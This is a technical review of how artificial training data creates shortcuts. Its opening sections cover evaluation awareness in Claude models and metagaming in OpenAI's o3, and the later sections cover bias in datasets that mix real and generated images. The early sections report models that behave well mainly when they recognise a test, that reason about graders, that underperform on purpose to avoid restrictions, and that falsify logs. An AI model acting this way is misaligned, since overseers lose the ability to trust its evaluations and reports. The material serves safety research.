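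The same problem arises in training and tests meant to make models behave well. Developers can't wait for a model to encounter a real chance to destroy evidence, so they write a scenario, called a honeypot, that offers one. If every serious temptation in training looks contrived, a model earns the same reward whether it follows the rule "don't do this, because it is harmful" or the rule "be careful, because this looks contrived". Only the first rule would help in a real case that didn't look contrived.

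Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's safety scenarios as some kind of test and then generally behaved unusually well. It explicitly commented on being tested or refused for that reason in about 13% of transcripts from the automated auditor, mostly in scenarios that were deliberately unusual or implausible. The UK AI Security Institute counted unprompted mentions of testing in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous mentions in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

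Sonnet 4.5 may mainly have become more likely to bring up the possibility that it is being tested, rather than better at recognizing tests. When UK AISI asked it directly to classify scenarios as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models.

Anthropic also tested whether recognition affected behaviour. Its researchers found directions in the model's internal activity that appeared to represent ideas like being tested or being in a fictional scenario, and suppressed them one at a time while the model worked through 100 honeypots. Without suppression, the model mentioned testing more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. Suppressing the directions reduced the mentions, and for some directions the rate of harmful actions rose to as much as 8 or 9%. Suppressing ten random directions of comparable size produced no harmful actions, so general damage to the model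 probably doesn't explain the rise.

This is fairly good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on treating the scenario as artificial, though most of it apparently did not. Even with the directions suppressed, the model did no worse than Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in about 11% of the same scenarios. The intervention is also crude, because suppressing a direction that represents fiction may affect more than the model's recognition of tests.

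### Did training on artificial scenarios cause it?

The experiments above show that a model can recognise artificial scenarios and that this recognition can change its behaviour. The evidence that training on such scenarios produced this tendency is indirect.

Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to recognise tests from its training environments. Anthropic could not fully explain the model's awareness of being tested, but expected the cause to be related to an expansion of its harmlessness training to cover behaviour similar to what the tests measured. Its staff reviewed the later stages of training and found that the model's remarks about being tested appeared largely in environments about high-stakes misconduct by agents. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker also attributes this awareness mostly to alignment fine-tuning, but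 as a personal understanding and not a measured result.

Opus 4.5 provides something closer to a test. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a forum post from the day of the model's release, reports that Anthropic had stopped training on honeypots. Anthropic confirms in the system card that, in contrast to Sonnet 4.5, it never trained Opus 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots. It instead used ordinary chat requests in which an unethical shortcut would have solved the user's problem.

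This seemed to work at first. UK AISI tested a preview of Opus 4.5 for willingness to sabotage research that might limit the autonomy of future models. According to the summary Anthropic reprints, the preview mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5.

| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprompted mentions of testing, without reasoning | 26.5% | 12.7% |
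| Unprompted mentions of testing, with reasoning | 36.3% | 17.1% |
| Telling tests from real use when asked | Baseline | 2–3% more accurate |

The Sonnet 4.5 rates are higher than the 16.6% from UK AISI's earlier round, but that round used different scenarios, so only comparisons within a round mean much. The bottom row is more informative, because the preview mentioned testing less often but was slightly better at recognising it. The change in training had therefore made the remarks less frequent without reducing the ability to recognise tests.

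The reduction did not last. Opus 4.5 mentioned testing more often as training continued, and by the end it did so about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic couldn't fully determine why. Its best guess is that it had also trained the model to think about the motives behind a user's request, and a test is one possible motive. If so, training on realistic conversations could produce the same tendency even without the scenarios.

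Recognising evaluations did seem to affect behaviour less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, as Anthropic concludes. When Anthropic suppressed the directions associated with this recognition in Opus 4.5, harmful behaviour in the automated audits rose only modestly, and suppressing random directions had a similar though weaker effect. Two of three honeypot-style evaluations showed no change. Anthropic notes, however, that it used somewhat different directions and evaluations for the two models. The models also differ in far more than their exposure to honeypots. A proper test would train two copies of one model that differed only in that exposure.

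### Metagaming

The strongest evidence that artificial safety scenarios are not the only cause comes from a different developer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. This part used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment environments. Over its course, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

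The researchers call the wider behaviour metagaming, after the term for using knowledge from outside a game to choose a move within it. It covers any reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lies outside the scenario's story. Such reasoning counts even if the model is wrong about these or doesn't distinguish a test from training. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests, and in one environment it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

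How much the model reasoned about being evaluated also depended on what was at stake. In one environment, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation. They used two versions, one in which a high score would prevent its deployment and one in which a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation grew over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Better detection of artificial settings can't explain that difference, because the researchers told the model about the evaluation in both versions.

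These results fit the argument in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* that a model benefits from working out what an environment rewards. A model that recognises an alignment test knows which behaviour will score well, so reinforcement learning can favour such reasoning even if every scenario is realistic. The main cause would then be the environment's reward rather than its artificial appearance. The two explanations are compatible, since an obviously artificial scenario probably makes the reward easier to guess. But they imply different remedies, and according to the post, more realistic scenarios probably would not help.

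Metagaming did not reliably make o3 behave better, which is a notable difference from Sonnet 4.5. Over this part of training, the rate of harmful actions stayed high or rose in many of the alignment environments. Later alignment training had very uneven effects:

| Environment | Metagaming before and after | Harmful actions before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
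| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The improvement in the log environment is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. The researchers were still developing ways to tell the two apart. Written metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

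The forum post's author objects specifically to training and testing a model on the same kind of honeypot, for much the same reason that a classifier's test images shouldn't come from the generator that made its training images. The author would rather train the model on openly hypothetical scenarios, then reward it for acting the same way in hypothetical and realistic ones, so that recognising a test no longer affects its behaviour.

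A reply to the post raises the concern that this could teach concealment, because the model would see that a scenario was hypothetical and learn to reason as if it had not. Grading only the final action might avoid this. Another reply argues that the method may find little inconsistency to correct. If the model treats everything in the training set as a test, it already behaves consistently there, and the training won't change how it acts elsewhere.

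## Mixing real and generated data: equal shares or separate stages

The simplest of the four remedies leaves the generator unchanged and changes only how developers combine its output with real data. They can pool the two in chosen proportions, weight the pooled examples, or train on one kind of data and then the other.

### Two ways to balance

Suppose a real collection has 2,000 bird photographs. On water there are 950 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, and on land there are 950 landbirds and 50 waterbirds. Uniform balancing adds generated pictures to the rare groups until every combination of bird and background is equally common, which takes 900 landbirds on water and 900 waterbirds on land. Additive balancing adds a generated set that is itself balanced, so the differences in group size remain. If that set also has 1,800 pictures, it contains 450 of each combination.

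| Group | Real | Added by uniform balancing | Added by additive balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 0 | 450 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 900 | 450 |
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 0 | 450 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 900 | 450 |

After uniform balancing, water appears behind 950 waterbirds and 950 landbirds, so the background alone doesn't predict the type of bird. But a network that can tell real pictures from generated ones can use the two-part rule from the first section: water means "waterbird" in real pictures and "landbird" in generated ones, and land means the reverse. This rule is right on 3,700 of the 3,800 pictures. The other 100 are the real pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and the rule will fail on every such picture when the network is used.

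With additive balancing, the background is uninformative within the generated set, so knowing both source and background doesn't help a network classify those pictures. But across the whole pool, 1,400 of the 1,900 pictures on water show waterbirds, and the old background rule is still right 74% of the time. To reach 3,700 correct answers, a network would have to use the background in real pictures and the bird in generated ones. That requires learning to recognise birds, and a network that can do so could use the same ability on real pictures. So additive balancing probably leaves a weaker source shortcut and a stronger background shortcut.

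Adding more generated pictures makes the background a less reliable shortcut. With 4,500 generated pictures of each combination, the background rule would be right only 54.5% of the time, but nine tenths of the collection would be generated.

### Why adding pictures can't remove the link

The theorem by Qraitem and colleagues that some link always remains covers any real collection in which two labels lean towards different backgrounds, as the two kinds of bird do here. For every collection made by adding generated pictures to it,

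P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

Adding generated pictures can't make the label independent of background and source together. Let T and T′ be the total numbers of waterbirds and landbirds after the additions. Independence would require real pictures on water to make up the same share of both totals, so 950/T = 50/T′, which means 19 times as many waterbirds as landbirds. It would require the same for real pictures on land, so 50/T = 950/T′, which means 19 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Generated pictures can change T and T′, but no values satisfy both equations.

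A quicker argument proves slightly more. The real pictures in the mixed collection are still the original 2,000. Waterbirds still appear in 95% of the real pictures on water and 5% of those on land, and these two rates can't both equal the overall share of waterbirds. This argument assumes only that the label depends on the background in the real data, so the conclusion also holds for a collection where both birds appear mostly on water but waterbirds more so, which the theorem's assumption excludes.

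Either way, the result depends on keeping every real picture and counting each one once. A designer could instead keep only 50 real pictures of each combination and add any balanced generated set, which would leave no link but discard 1,800 of the 2,000 photographs. Weighting the real pictures also removes the link, without discarding any of them.

The theorem also proves only that a cue exists, not that a network will use it. The proof doesn't depend on what the pictures look like, so it holds even for a perfect generator, where the source would exist only in the designer's records and no network could detect it. Conditional mutual information would measure the strength of the link over the whole collection, but the theorem sets no minimum for it. Experiments are needed to determine how much networks rely on the cue.

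### Weighting by background and source

Reweighting by nuisance factor and source means choosing weights so that both labels count equally within every combination of background and source. In the additive collection, each of the 100 real exceptions gets a weight of 19 and every other picture a weight of 1. This removes the link between background and label from the weighted collection.

Reweighting doesn't work for the uniform collection as described above, because that collection has 900 generated landbirds on water but no generated waterbirds on water, and no weight can make up for an empty group. A designer who plans to reweight should also generate some of the common combinations, even though the real collection has plenty of them.

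The method also has drawbacks. Someone must label the background of every real picture. Treating source as part of the group doubles the number of groups, and the rare real ones stay small. A weight of 19 makes 50 photographs count as 950 but adds no new birds, and a large network can memorise 50 photographs.

Qraitem and colleagues tried three corrections of this general kind on mixed collections. The first, proposed by Sagawa and colleagues, gives most weight to the group with the highest error. The second samples every group equally often. The third, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set. Worst-group accuracy averaged 52.6% over all their datasets with additive balancing alone, and 69.0% with the corrections added. They attribute some of this gain to correcting for source, which is plausible, but the same methods also correct for the background,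 so correcting for source can't account for all 16 points.

### Training in two stages

From Fake to Real uses generated and real pictures in separate stages. In the first stage, a network trains only on generated pictures, with equal numbers of every combination of label and nuisance factor. In the second, it continues training only on real ones. All the pictures within a stage come from the same kind of source, so source can't help to predict the label at any point in training.

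The network could still relearn the background shortcut in the second stage, which uses the biased real collection. The method relies on the network having already learned to recognise the birds in the first stage, which should make it less likely to switch to the background. A developer can also add a bias correction in the second stage. It has half as many groups because it only has to handle the background.

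Qraitem and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first task is to classify celebrities as smiling or not, with gender as the nuisance factor, and the second is to predict gender from a face, with age as the nuisance factor. The third dataset, SpuCo Animals, has big and small dogs indoors and outdoors, and waterbirds and landbirds on water and land. To vary the bias, they removed real pictures from the rare groups so that the common combination made up 90% to 99.9% of a class (at least 95% for the animals). They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave every method the same number of them.

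On average, staged training reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.3%, against 52.6% for additive balancing. Adding the bias corrections raised additive balancing to 69.0%, which removes most of that difference. The practical advantage of staging is therefore mostly convenience, because it uses ordinary training and doesn't need background labels for the real pictures. The designer still has to know the nuisance factor to write the prompts. Combining staged training with equal sampling or with extra weight on the worst group added about three points.

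These are the results on real pictures of animals, averaged over the levels of bias:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real pictures only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated pictures only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Both, additive balancing | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Both, uniform balancing | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

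Mixing was clearly better than using real pictures alone. The uniform row would be close to zero if the networks had followed the background-and-source rule completely, so the cue that the theorem guarantees was at most a partial shortcut here. Additive balancing did no better on the worst group than generated pictures alone. The biased real photographs apparently cancelled whatever the network gained from seeing real animals, although worst-group figures for mixed training vary by 6 to 8 points between runs.

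The order of the stages hardly affected the average score but changed the worst group's score by 13 points. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that a network trained last on generated images overfits to them.

### How much of the gain comes from separating the sources?

Staged training differs from mixing in more than how it handles the source of the images. For example, it gives the network an extra round of training on relevant pictures, which might help regardless of their balance. To test this on the celebrity faces, Qraitem and colleagues gave the generated set the same gender bias as the real one.

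| First stage | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.9% |
| Generated faces as biased as the real ones | 69.6% |
| Generated faces, gender not mentioned in the prompt | 77.6% |
| Generated faces, balanced by gender | 82.3% |

Balance clearly matters, but biased generated faces still produced nearly half of the full gain, and balancing can't explain that part. In the third row, leaving gender out of the prompt lowered the score by almost five points. The researchers think the likely reason is Stable Diffusion's own gender imbalance.

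Very low learning rates may help explain why the second stage doesn't undo the first. The researchers list some as low as 10⁻⁹ for their method. Their optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so even 100,000 steps at that setting would move a weight by about 0.0001. In those runs, the real photographs can hardly have changed what the network learned from the generated ones. For the animals, the researchers also let the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, adapt to real photographs, and that could account for part of the improvement between generated-only and staged training. Other runs used much larger learning rates, so small updates can't be the whole explanation, but they suggest that staging works partly by limiting how much the network learns from the biased real photographs.

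More direct evidence about the source comes from testing the same animal networks on generated pictures.

| Method | Worst group, real test | Worst group, generated test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform balancing | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Additive balancing | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Generated, then real | 72.6% | 89.2% |

The additive network's worst-group accuracy was 32 points higher on generated pictures than on real ones, as expected if it looks at the animal in generated pictures and the background in real ones. However, the staged network also did 17 points better on generated pictures, so they may simply be easier. The gap for uniform balancing was only 9 points. Under that method, the source shortcut reverses the background rule in generated pictures, so a network using it should do worst on generated waterbirds on water and generated landbirds on land, the combinations that are common in real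 life. Accuracy for each group would test this much better than worst-group accuracy does.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer, provide some anecdotal support. Networks trained on mixed data sometimes responded to flaws in the generated dogs, such as a three-toed paw. In plots of the networks' internal representations, real and generated pictures formed separate clusters after mixed training but lay closer together after staged training. Separate clusters show that a network represents the difference, though it might not use it to choose a label.

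Another of their experiments could have strengthened the evidence that networks trained on mixed data rely on the source, but its results were inconclusive. They degraded the generated faces with blur, noise and coarse pixels, which should make the source easier to detect. If networks trained on mixed data rely on the source, this should reduce their accuracy more than that of staged networks. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points for uniform balancing, 7.3 for additive balancing and 5.6 for staged training, but runs differed by up to 13 points, so these drops are indistinguishable. The networks may already have been able to detect the source so easily that making it more obvious changed nothing.

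The advantage of staged training seems robust, since it also appeared with a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one in the main experiments. On celebrity faces, that network scored 82.8% on the worst group with staged training, 64.9% with uniform balancing and 60.1% with additive balancing. It is less certain that the advantage comes from how staging handles the difference between real and generated images.

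### Why equal shares were enough for heart scans

Babu and colleagues found that accuracy was steady when each class had about as many real images as generated ones, and they recommended a balanced mix. Both bird collections already meet that condition, but they still contain the link that the theorem describes. Each collection has 1,000 real and 900 generated images of waterbirds, and the same numbers for landbirds.

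The two findings are compatible because the digits and heart scans had no known nuisance factor tied to the label. Without a nuisance factor B, the requirement P(Y | B, G) = P(Y) reduces to P(Y | G) = P(Y), which equal shares satisfy. When there is one, the label mix must be the same in every combination of background and source, and adding pictures to a biased collection can't achieve that.

The advice to use equal shares is sound only as far as the designer knows that the real data has no other shortcut, which is hard to know. *SAGE* (2026) points out that a few visual subtypes can dominate each group even in a hand-balanced collection. Its method finds subgroups within a class and learns a separate prompt for each, so that the generator can produce them evenly without relying only on the named nuisance factor.

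### Tests on medical scans

Two later projects compared pooling with staging on much larger medical datasets. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) used 66,000 real chest X-rays and about 565,000 generated ones. For each real radiology report, they generated X-rays of patients of both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They then tested their classifiers on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions.

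The accuracy measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. Compared with training on real X-rays alone, pooling improved it by 2.7% on average and staging by 6.5%. On new X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, pooling made almost no difference (0.770 against 0.772), while staging reached 0.798. Staging did best on three of the four outside datasets and about the same as pooling on the fourth.

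This gain probably didn't come from removing a source shortcut. The researchers kept the disease rates of the real data when they generated the X-rays, so whether an X-ray was real or generated revealed little about the diagnosis. A more ordinary explanation is that the staged classifier finished training on real X-rays, while almost 90% of the pool was generated. The pooled classifier also began from a network already trained on everyday photographs, while the staged one began from scratch. Starting from scratch is normally a handicap, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gain, but it means the comparison changed two things at once.

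The theory is about subgroups, where the results are less favourable to staging. Moroianu and colleagues measured how often each classifier found nothing wrong with a sick patient, and calculated the gap between the best and worst subgroups. All the methods that used generated X-rays narrowed this gap. But for subgroups defined by sex and age, training only on generated X-rays narrowed it most, followed by pooling and then staging. Finishing on biased real data may have brought back some of the bias.

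Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, came closer to holding the data fixed when they trained classifiers to detect signs of COVID-19 in chest CT scans. Both methods used the same 40,000 generated images, evenly divided by sex, age group and diagnosis, but the pooled classifier also had 500 real images and the staged one had 585. The team scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

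| Training | Mean MCC over subgroups | Worst subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated images pooled with 500 real | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| Generated images, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |
| All 58,499 real images, no generated ones | 0.784 | 0.172 |

Eighty-five extra images can't plausibly explain such a difference, and the researchers conclude that the schedule does. But the schedule also gave the real images more weight. In the pool, generated images outnumbered them 80 to 1, so they had almost no influence on training, whereas the staged classifier trained only on real images in its second stage. A fairer control would be a pool that drew half of every batch from the real images, but none of the 22 training set-ups did this.

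Pooling worked much better when real images were plentiful. With 40,000 real and 40,000 generated images, mean MCC was 0.852 and the worst subgroup scored about 0.31, both better than with real images alone. This fits the explanation that the small pool failed because the generated images swamped the real ones.

The first-stage data had to be balanced here too. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave the generated images the same demographic mix as the real ones, staged training stayed about 0.12 below the balanced version. It was also worse than training on real images alone, however many real images the second stage used. With the celebrity faces, by contrast, even biased generated images helped.

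The experiment's main claim, that staging needs only a hundredth of the real data, seems overstated for two reasons. First, the researchers had trained their generator on 62,829 other real images from the same collection, which a hospital with only 585 images couldn't have done. Second, the generated set may not be balanced by age. A separate classifier identified the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the generated images they checked, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five groups. Either the classifier was poor or the generator's images often didn't match the age in the prompt.

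### Reversing the order

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Fair*, trained on biased real faces first and balanced generated faces second, the order that did worse on the animals. This order is appealing because the final training data contains no link between the label and the nuisance factor. But the network may adapt to the peculiarities of generated faces and get worse on real ones.

To limit this, they updated only selected parts of the network in the second stage. They compared the changes that three collections would make to each part: the biased real faces, a generated set with a similar bias, and the balanced generated set. If the first two would change a part in much the same way, that part is not very sensitive to the source. If the last two would change it differently, it matters for the bias. The second stage updates only the parts that meet both conditions. These are the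 worst-group accuracies on real faces:

| Training | Smiling, biased by gender | Smiling, biased by age | Gender, biased by ethnicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real faces only | 71.5% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| Pooled with a balanced generated set | 73.7% | 78.1% | 82.1% |
| Real collection rebalanced | 75.1% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Real, then generated, updating everything | 82.7% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Real, then generated, updating selected parts | 84.2% | 87.8% | 84.3% |

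Pooling the real and generated data barely helped in the first two tasks, while training on them in separate stages helped a lot. In the third, pooling and updating everything in a second stage differed by less than a point. The selection step added one to two points in each task, so most of the benefit came from the separate stages.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the opposite order, and their networks, generator and training settings differed from those in the animal experiment, so the two results don't show which order is better. Pooling was the weakest option in both. The better order may depend on whether the bias in the real data is worse than the flaws in the generated data.

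### When simple mixing works

Other experiments found that plain mixing helped quite a lot. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, trained an ordinary classifier and collected the training pictures that it got wrong. They grouped these pictures into clusters of similar ones and sampled a fifth of them. In each sampled picture they located the region that had misled the classifier, such as the bed behind a dog, kept that region, and had Stable Diffusion redraw the rest to match the true label. Then they simply added the new pictures to the real ones. Worst-group accuracy on real pictures rose from 62.2% to 75.3% on a small collection of cats and dogs, from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds, and from 45.6% to 69.6% on hair colour in celebrity photographs. (Their text gives the last gain as 9.7 points, but the figures in their table make it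 24.)

*DDB* (2025) uses a related form of uniform balancing. It takes a picture from a common group, such as a waterbird on water, and regenerates only the animal, so the new rare-group images keep real backgrounds.

*Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, from 2026, is a harder case for the theory.

Researchers added generated photographs for the rare classes in a system that classifies medical conditions from faces, so whether an image was real or generated carried information about its label. Accuracy on real photographs still rose, from 68.8% to 74.3% for one of the two models tested, and the average over classes rose by about the same amount. With many classes, detecting that an image is generated only narrows the choice to the rarer ones, and the network still has to use the face to pick one. A source cue is probably most dangerous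 when there are only two labels, because the cue alone can then be enough to predict the label.

This is consistent with Qraitem and colleagues, whose mixed collections also beat real pictures alone on the animals. A network can perform better with a partial source shortcut than with the full background shortcut it had before. But a designer needs to know how mixing compares with staging or reweighting, which these experiments mostly don't test.

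### Does generated data add anything to weighting?

*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that adding generated examples of a rare class amounts to weighting the real ones more heavily, plus an error. The bird example shows the idea. Let p be the true distribution of landbirds on water and g the generator's version of it. Uniform balancing trains on 50 real pictures and 900 generated ones, and

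50p + 900g = 950p + 900(g − p).

The first term on the right is what a designer would get by giving each real picture a weight of 19. The second is the generator's error, which includes any generator signature and is zero only if g equals p. On this view, a designer should weight the real pictures, which takes no extra work, and leave out the generator.

One response is to estimate the generator's error and subtract it. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) also generates examples of the common class, which has enough real examples for comparison, and uses the difference between the real and generated ones to estimate the difference in the rare class. This works only to the extent that the generator makes similar errors in both classes, and the gain is small when the generator is already accurate.

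The objection also relies on treating the 50 photographs as the distribution p, when they are only a sample from it. Weighting them by 19 repeats the same 50 birds, while a generator trained on a very large collection can supply poses and species that they lack. Whether this added variety outweighs the error depends on how many real exceptions there are.

The experiments are roughly consistent with that. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to pictures that a first network misclassified, reached 86.4% accuracy on the worst group without any generated pictures. Li and colleagues got 77.9% by adding generated pictures alone, and combining the two methods reached only 88.3%. On the cats and dogs, which number just 1,664 pictures, the combination beat Just Train Twice by 12 points. Qraitem and colleagues found that training first on generated pictures improved on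 equal sampling of the groups by an average of 13 points, in tests where the bias went as high as 99.9%. At that level, only one picture in a class of 1,000 goes against the bias, so weighting can only repeat that picture.

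## Putting every class through the same generator

Controlling the mix leaves the generator's marks on some items and not on others. A different remedy is to put the same marks on every class. Let A stand for all the marks that a generator leaves on an item. A model can predict the label from A only if the marks are more common under one label than under another. If

P(A | Y = waterbird) = P(A | Y = landbird)

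within each kind of background, the marks say nothing about the bird, however easy they are to detect. The designer doesn't have to find the marks, remove them or even know what they are.

The remedy also gets around the theorem from the previous section. The rule that combines background and source works only if a network can tell real pictures from generated ones. If the designer passes the 2,000 photographs through the generator as well, the designer's records still link label, background and source, but the network can no longer identify the source from the picture.

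*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors overfitted to features of fake articles written by language models. Its remedy was to add ChatGPT paraphrases of true articles to the training set, so that a language model's style appeared in both the true and fake classes.

### When every edited caption is wrong

The best-studied case is image-caption training. CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model, scores how well a caption fits a picture, but it is poor at telling apart captions with small differences. For one picture of brown grass, it scored "blue grass" slightly above "brown grass". Developers therefore fine-tune it on hard negatives, which are captions altered so that they no longer fit the picture, such as "blue grass" here. But if every altered caption in training is wrong, the model can learn to reject altered captions without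 learning what the alteration means.

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with hard positives, which are captions with an equally small change that keeps the meaning. One fine-tuned model correctly ranked "brown grass" above "blue grass" but ranked "chestnut grass" below both.

Their test set has 56,191 examples, each a picture with three captions: the original, a hard negative from an existing benchmark and a new hard positive. In about half of the examples, the edits replace a word or phrase. For the hard positives, the researchers wrote one fixed substitute for each of 14 relations and 24 attributes. For example, "next to" becomes "near" in the hard positive and "far from" in the hard negative. In the rest, the edits swap phrases. If the original caption is "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative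 describes an open cat and a crouched door, while the hard positive keeps the descriptions intact and mentions the door first.

The usual test asks whether the original caption scores higher than the hard negative. The stricter test requires both correct captions to score higher. The researchers also counted how often the hard negative landed between the two correct captions, which they call brittleness. These are the results for replaced words:

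| Model | Usual test | Stricter test | Brittleness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| SVLC (hard negatives) | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM (hard negatives and new descriptions of the picture) | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DAC-LLM gained 26 points over CLIP on the usual test but only 2 on the stricter one. On average, it scored the hard positives (0.131) slightly below the hard negatives (0.134), and both well below the originals (0.160).

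Most of the models still learned something from fine-tuning on hard negatives. On the stricter test, five of the seven fine-tuned models beat plain CLIP on replacements, and six beat it on swaps.

Kamath and colleagues explain the failure as "perturbation detection". Every alteration in training makes the caption wrong, so a model can minimise its loss by checking that a caption roughly fits the picture and looks unaltered. They argue that this rule is general because it carries over from one kind of edit to the other, but the evidence that it carries over is weak. Models trained on replacements were slightly more brittle on swaps than CLIP (23.2% on average against 21.7%), while the two trained on swaps were less brittle than CLIP on replacements (20.7% against 23.2%).

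Odd wording may account for part of the effect. The fixed substitutes produced captions such as "ingesting woman" and "edge of chestnut beach", which a model trained to score strange phrases lower would penalize. That would still be the same kind of shortcut, since older programs for making hard negatives often produced nonsense. *SugarCrepe* (2023) found that models given only the captions could beat CLIP on most benchmarks of the time by choosing the more sensible or fluent one.

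### Adding edits that keep the meaning

Kamath and colleagues then made one hard positive and one hard negative for each of 591,753 captions and fine-tuned CLIP both with and without the hard positives.

| Training | Usual test, replacements | Stricter test, replacements | Brittleness, replacements | Stricter test, swaps | Brittleness, swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 60.5% | 25.1% |
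| Both | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 22.9% |

The hard positives helped only a little, and on swaps the model stayed more brittle than CLIP without fine-tuning. A model trained on hard positives alone learned the opposite rule, that alterations never matter. It had the lowest brittleness on replacements (15.8%) but scored only 58.5% on the usual test, below CLIP. A model can get a low brittleness score by ignoring edits, so the score is little use by itself.

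Training on positives of one edit type did not prevent brittleness on the other. A model trained on replacement positives and replacement hard negatives had a brittleness of 26.5% on swaps, higher than a model trained on hard negatives of both types and no positives. A training set probably needs meaning-preserving examples of every type of edit that appears among its negatives.

Ordinary paraphrases don't seem to be a substitute. When SVLC adds them, its score on the stricter test hardly changes for replacements (45.0%) and falls from 61.6% to 45.4% for swaps. The researchers write that the paraphrases clearly made the model more brittle, but in their own results brittleness on replacements fell from 39.9% to 29.8%. Their explanation for the poor accuracy is still reasonable. A paraphrase changes the whole sentence while a hard negative changes one phrase, so the model can infer the label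 from the size of the change.

Llama 2, a language model, wrote the positive edits in this experiment, and an older procedure called CREPE produced the negative ones, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the same-generator view. Llama 2 also tended to correct grammatical mistakes in the original captions, so good grammar could have become a sign of a matching caption. The hard positives in the test set did not come from Llama 2, so its signature can't explain the improvement there, though it may have made the improvement smaller.

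### One generator for both kinds of caption

Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, came closer. They used one language model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to write both the matching and the non-matching captions. The two prompts are nearly identical. Each asks for a minor change to one word or phrase, but they differ in whether the change must keep the meaning. One reason the researchers gave for this design is that both kinds of caption would share the same artifacts.

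They also generated a picture for each new caption. A non-matching caption is therefore wrong for the original photograph but right for its own picture, so no caption is wrong everywhere. Counting the pairs within one such group shows what the matching captions add:

| Picture | Caption | Pairs that match, non-matching edits only | Pairs that match, both kinds of edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | Real | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
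| Real | Generated | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Generated | Real | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Generated | Generated | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 |

If the only edits are non-matching ones, a model can label every pair correctly with a shortcut, calling it a match when the picture and caption are both real or both generated. Once matching edits are added, that rule does no better than guessing in every row but the first. Pairing a real photograph with a real caption from another photograph gives a real pair that doesn't match, but the model can usually reject such pairs on subject matter alone.

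Li and Li tested the effect on four benchmarks. ARO, VL-CheckList and SugarCrepe pair each image with one right and one wrong caption. SugarCrepe++ adds a second right caption in different words, much like the stricter test above.

| Training | ARO | VL-CheckList | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real pairs only | 60.5% | 72.6% | 79.4% | 64.9% | 69.3% |
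| Adding non-matching edits | 72.1% | 74.7% | 86.4% | 58.0% | 72.8% |
| Adding both kinds of edit | 74.1% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 66.4% | 75.6% |

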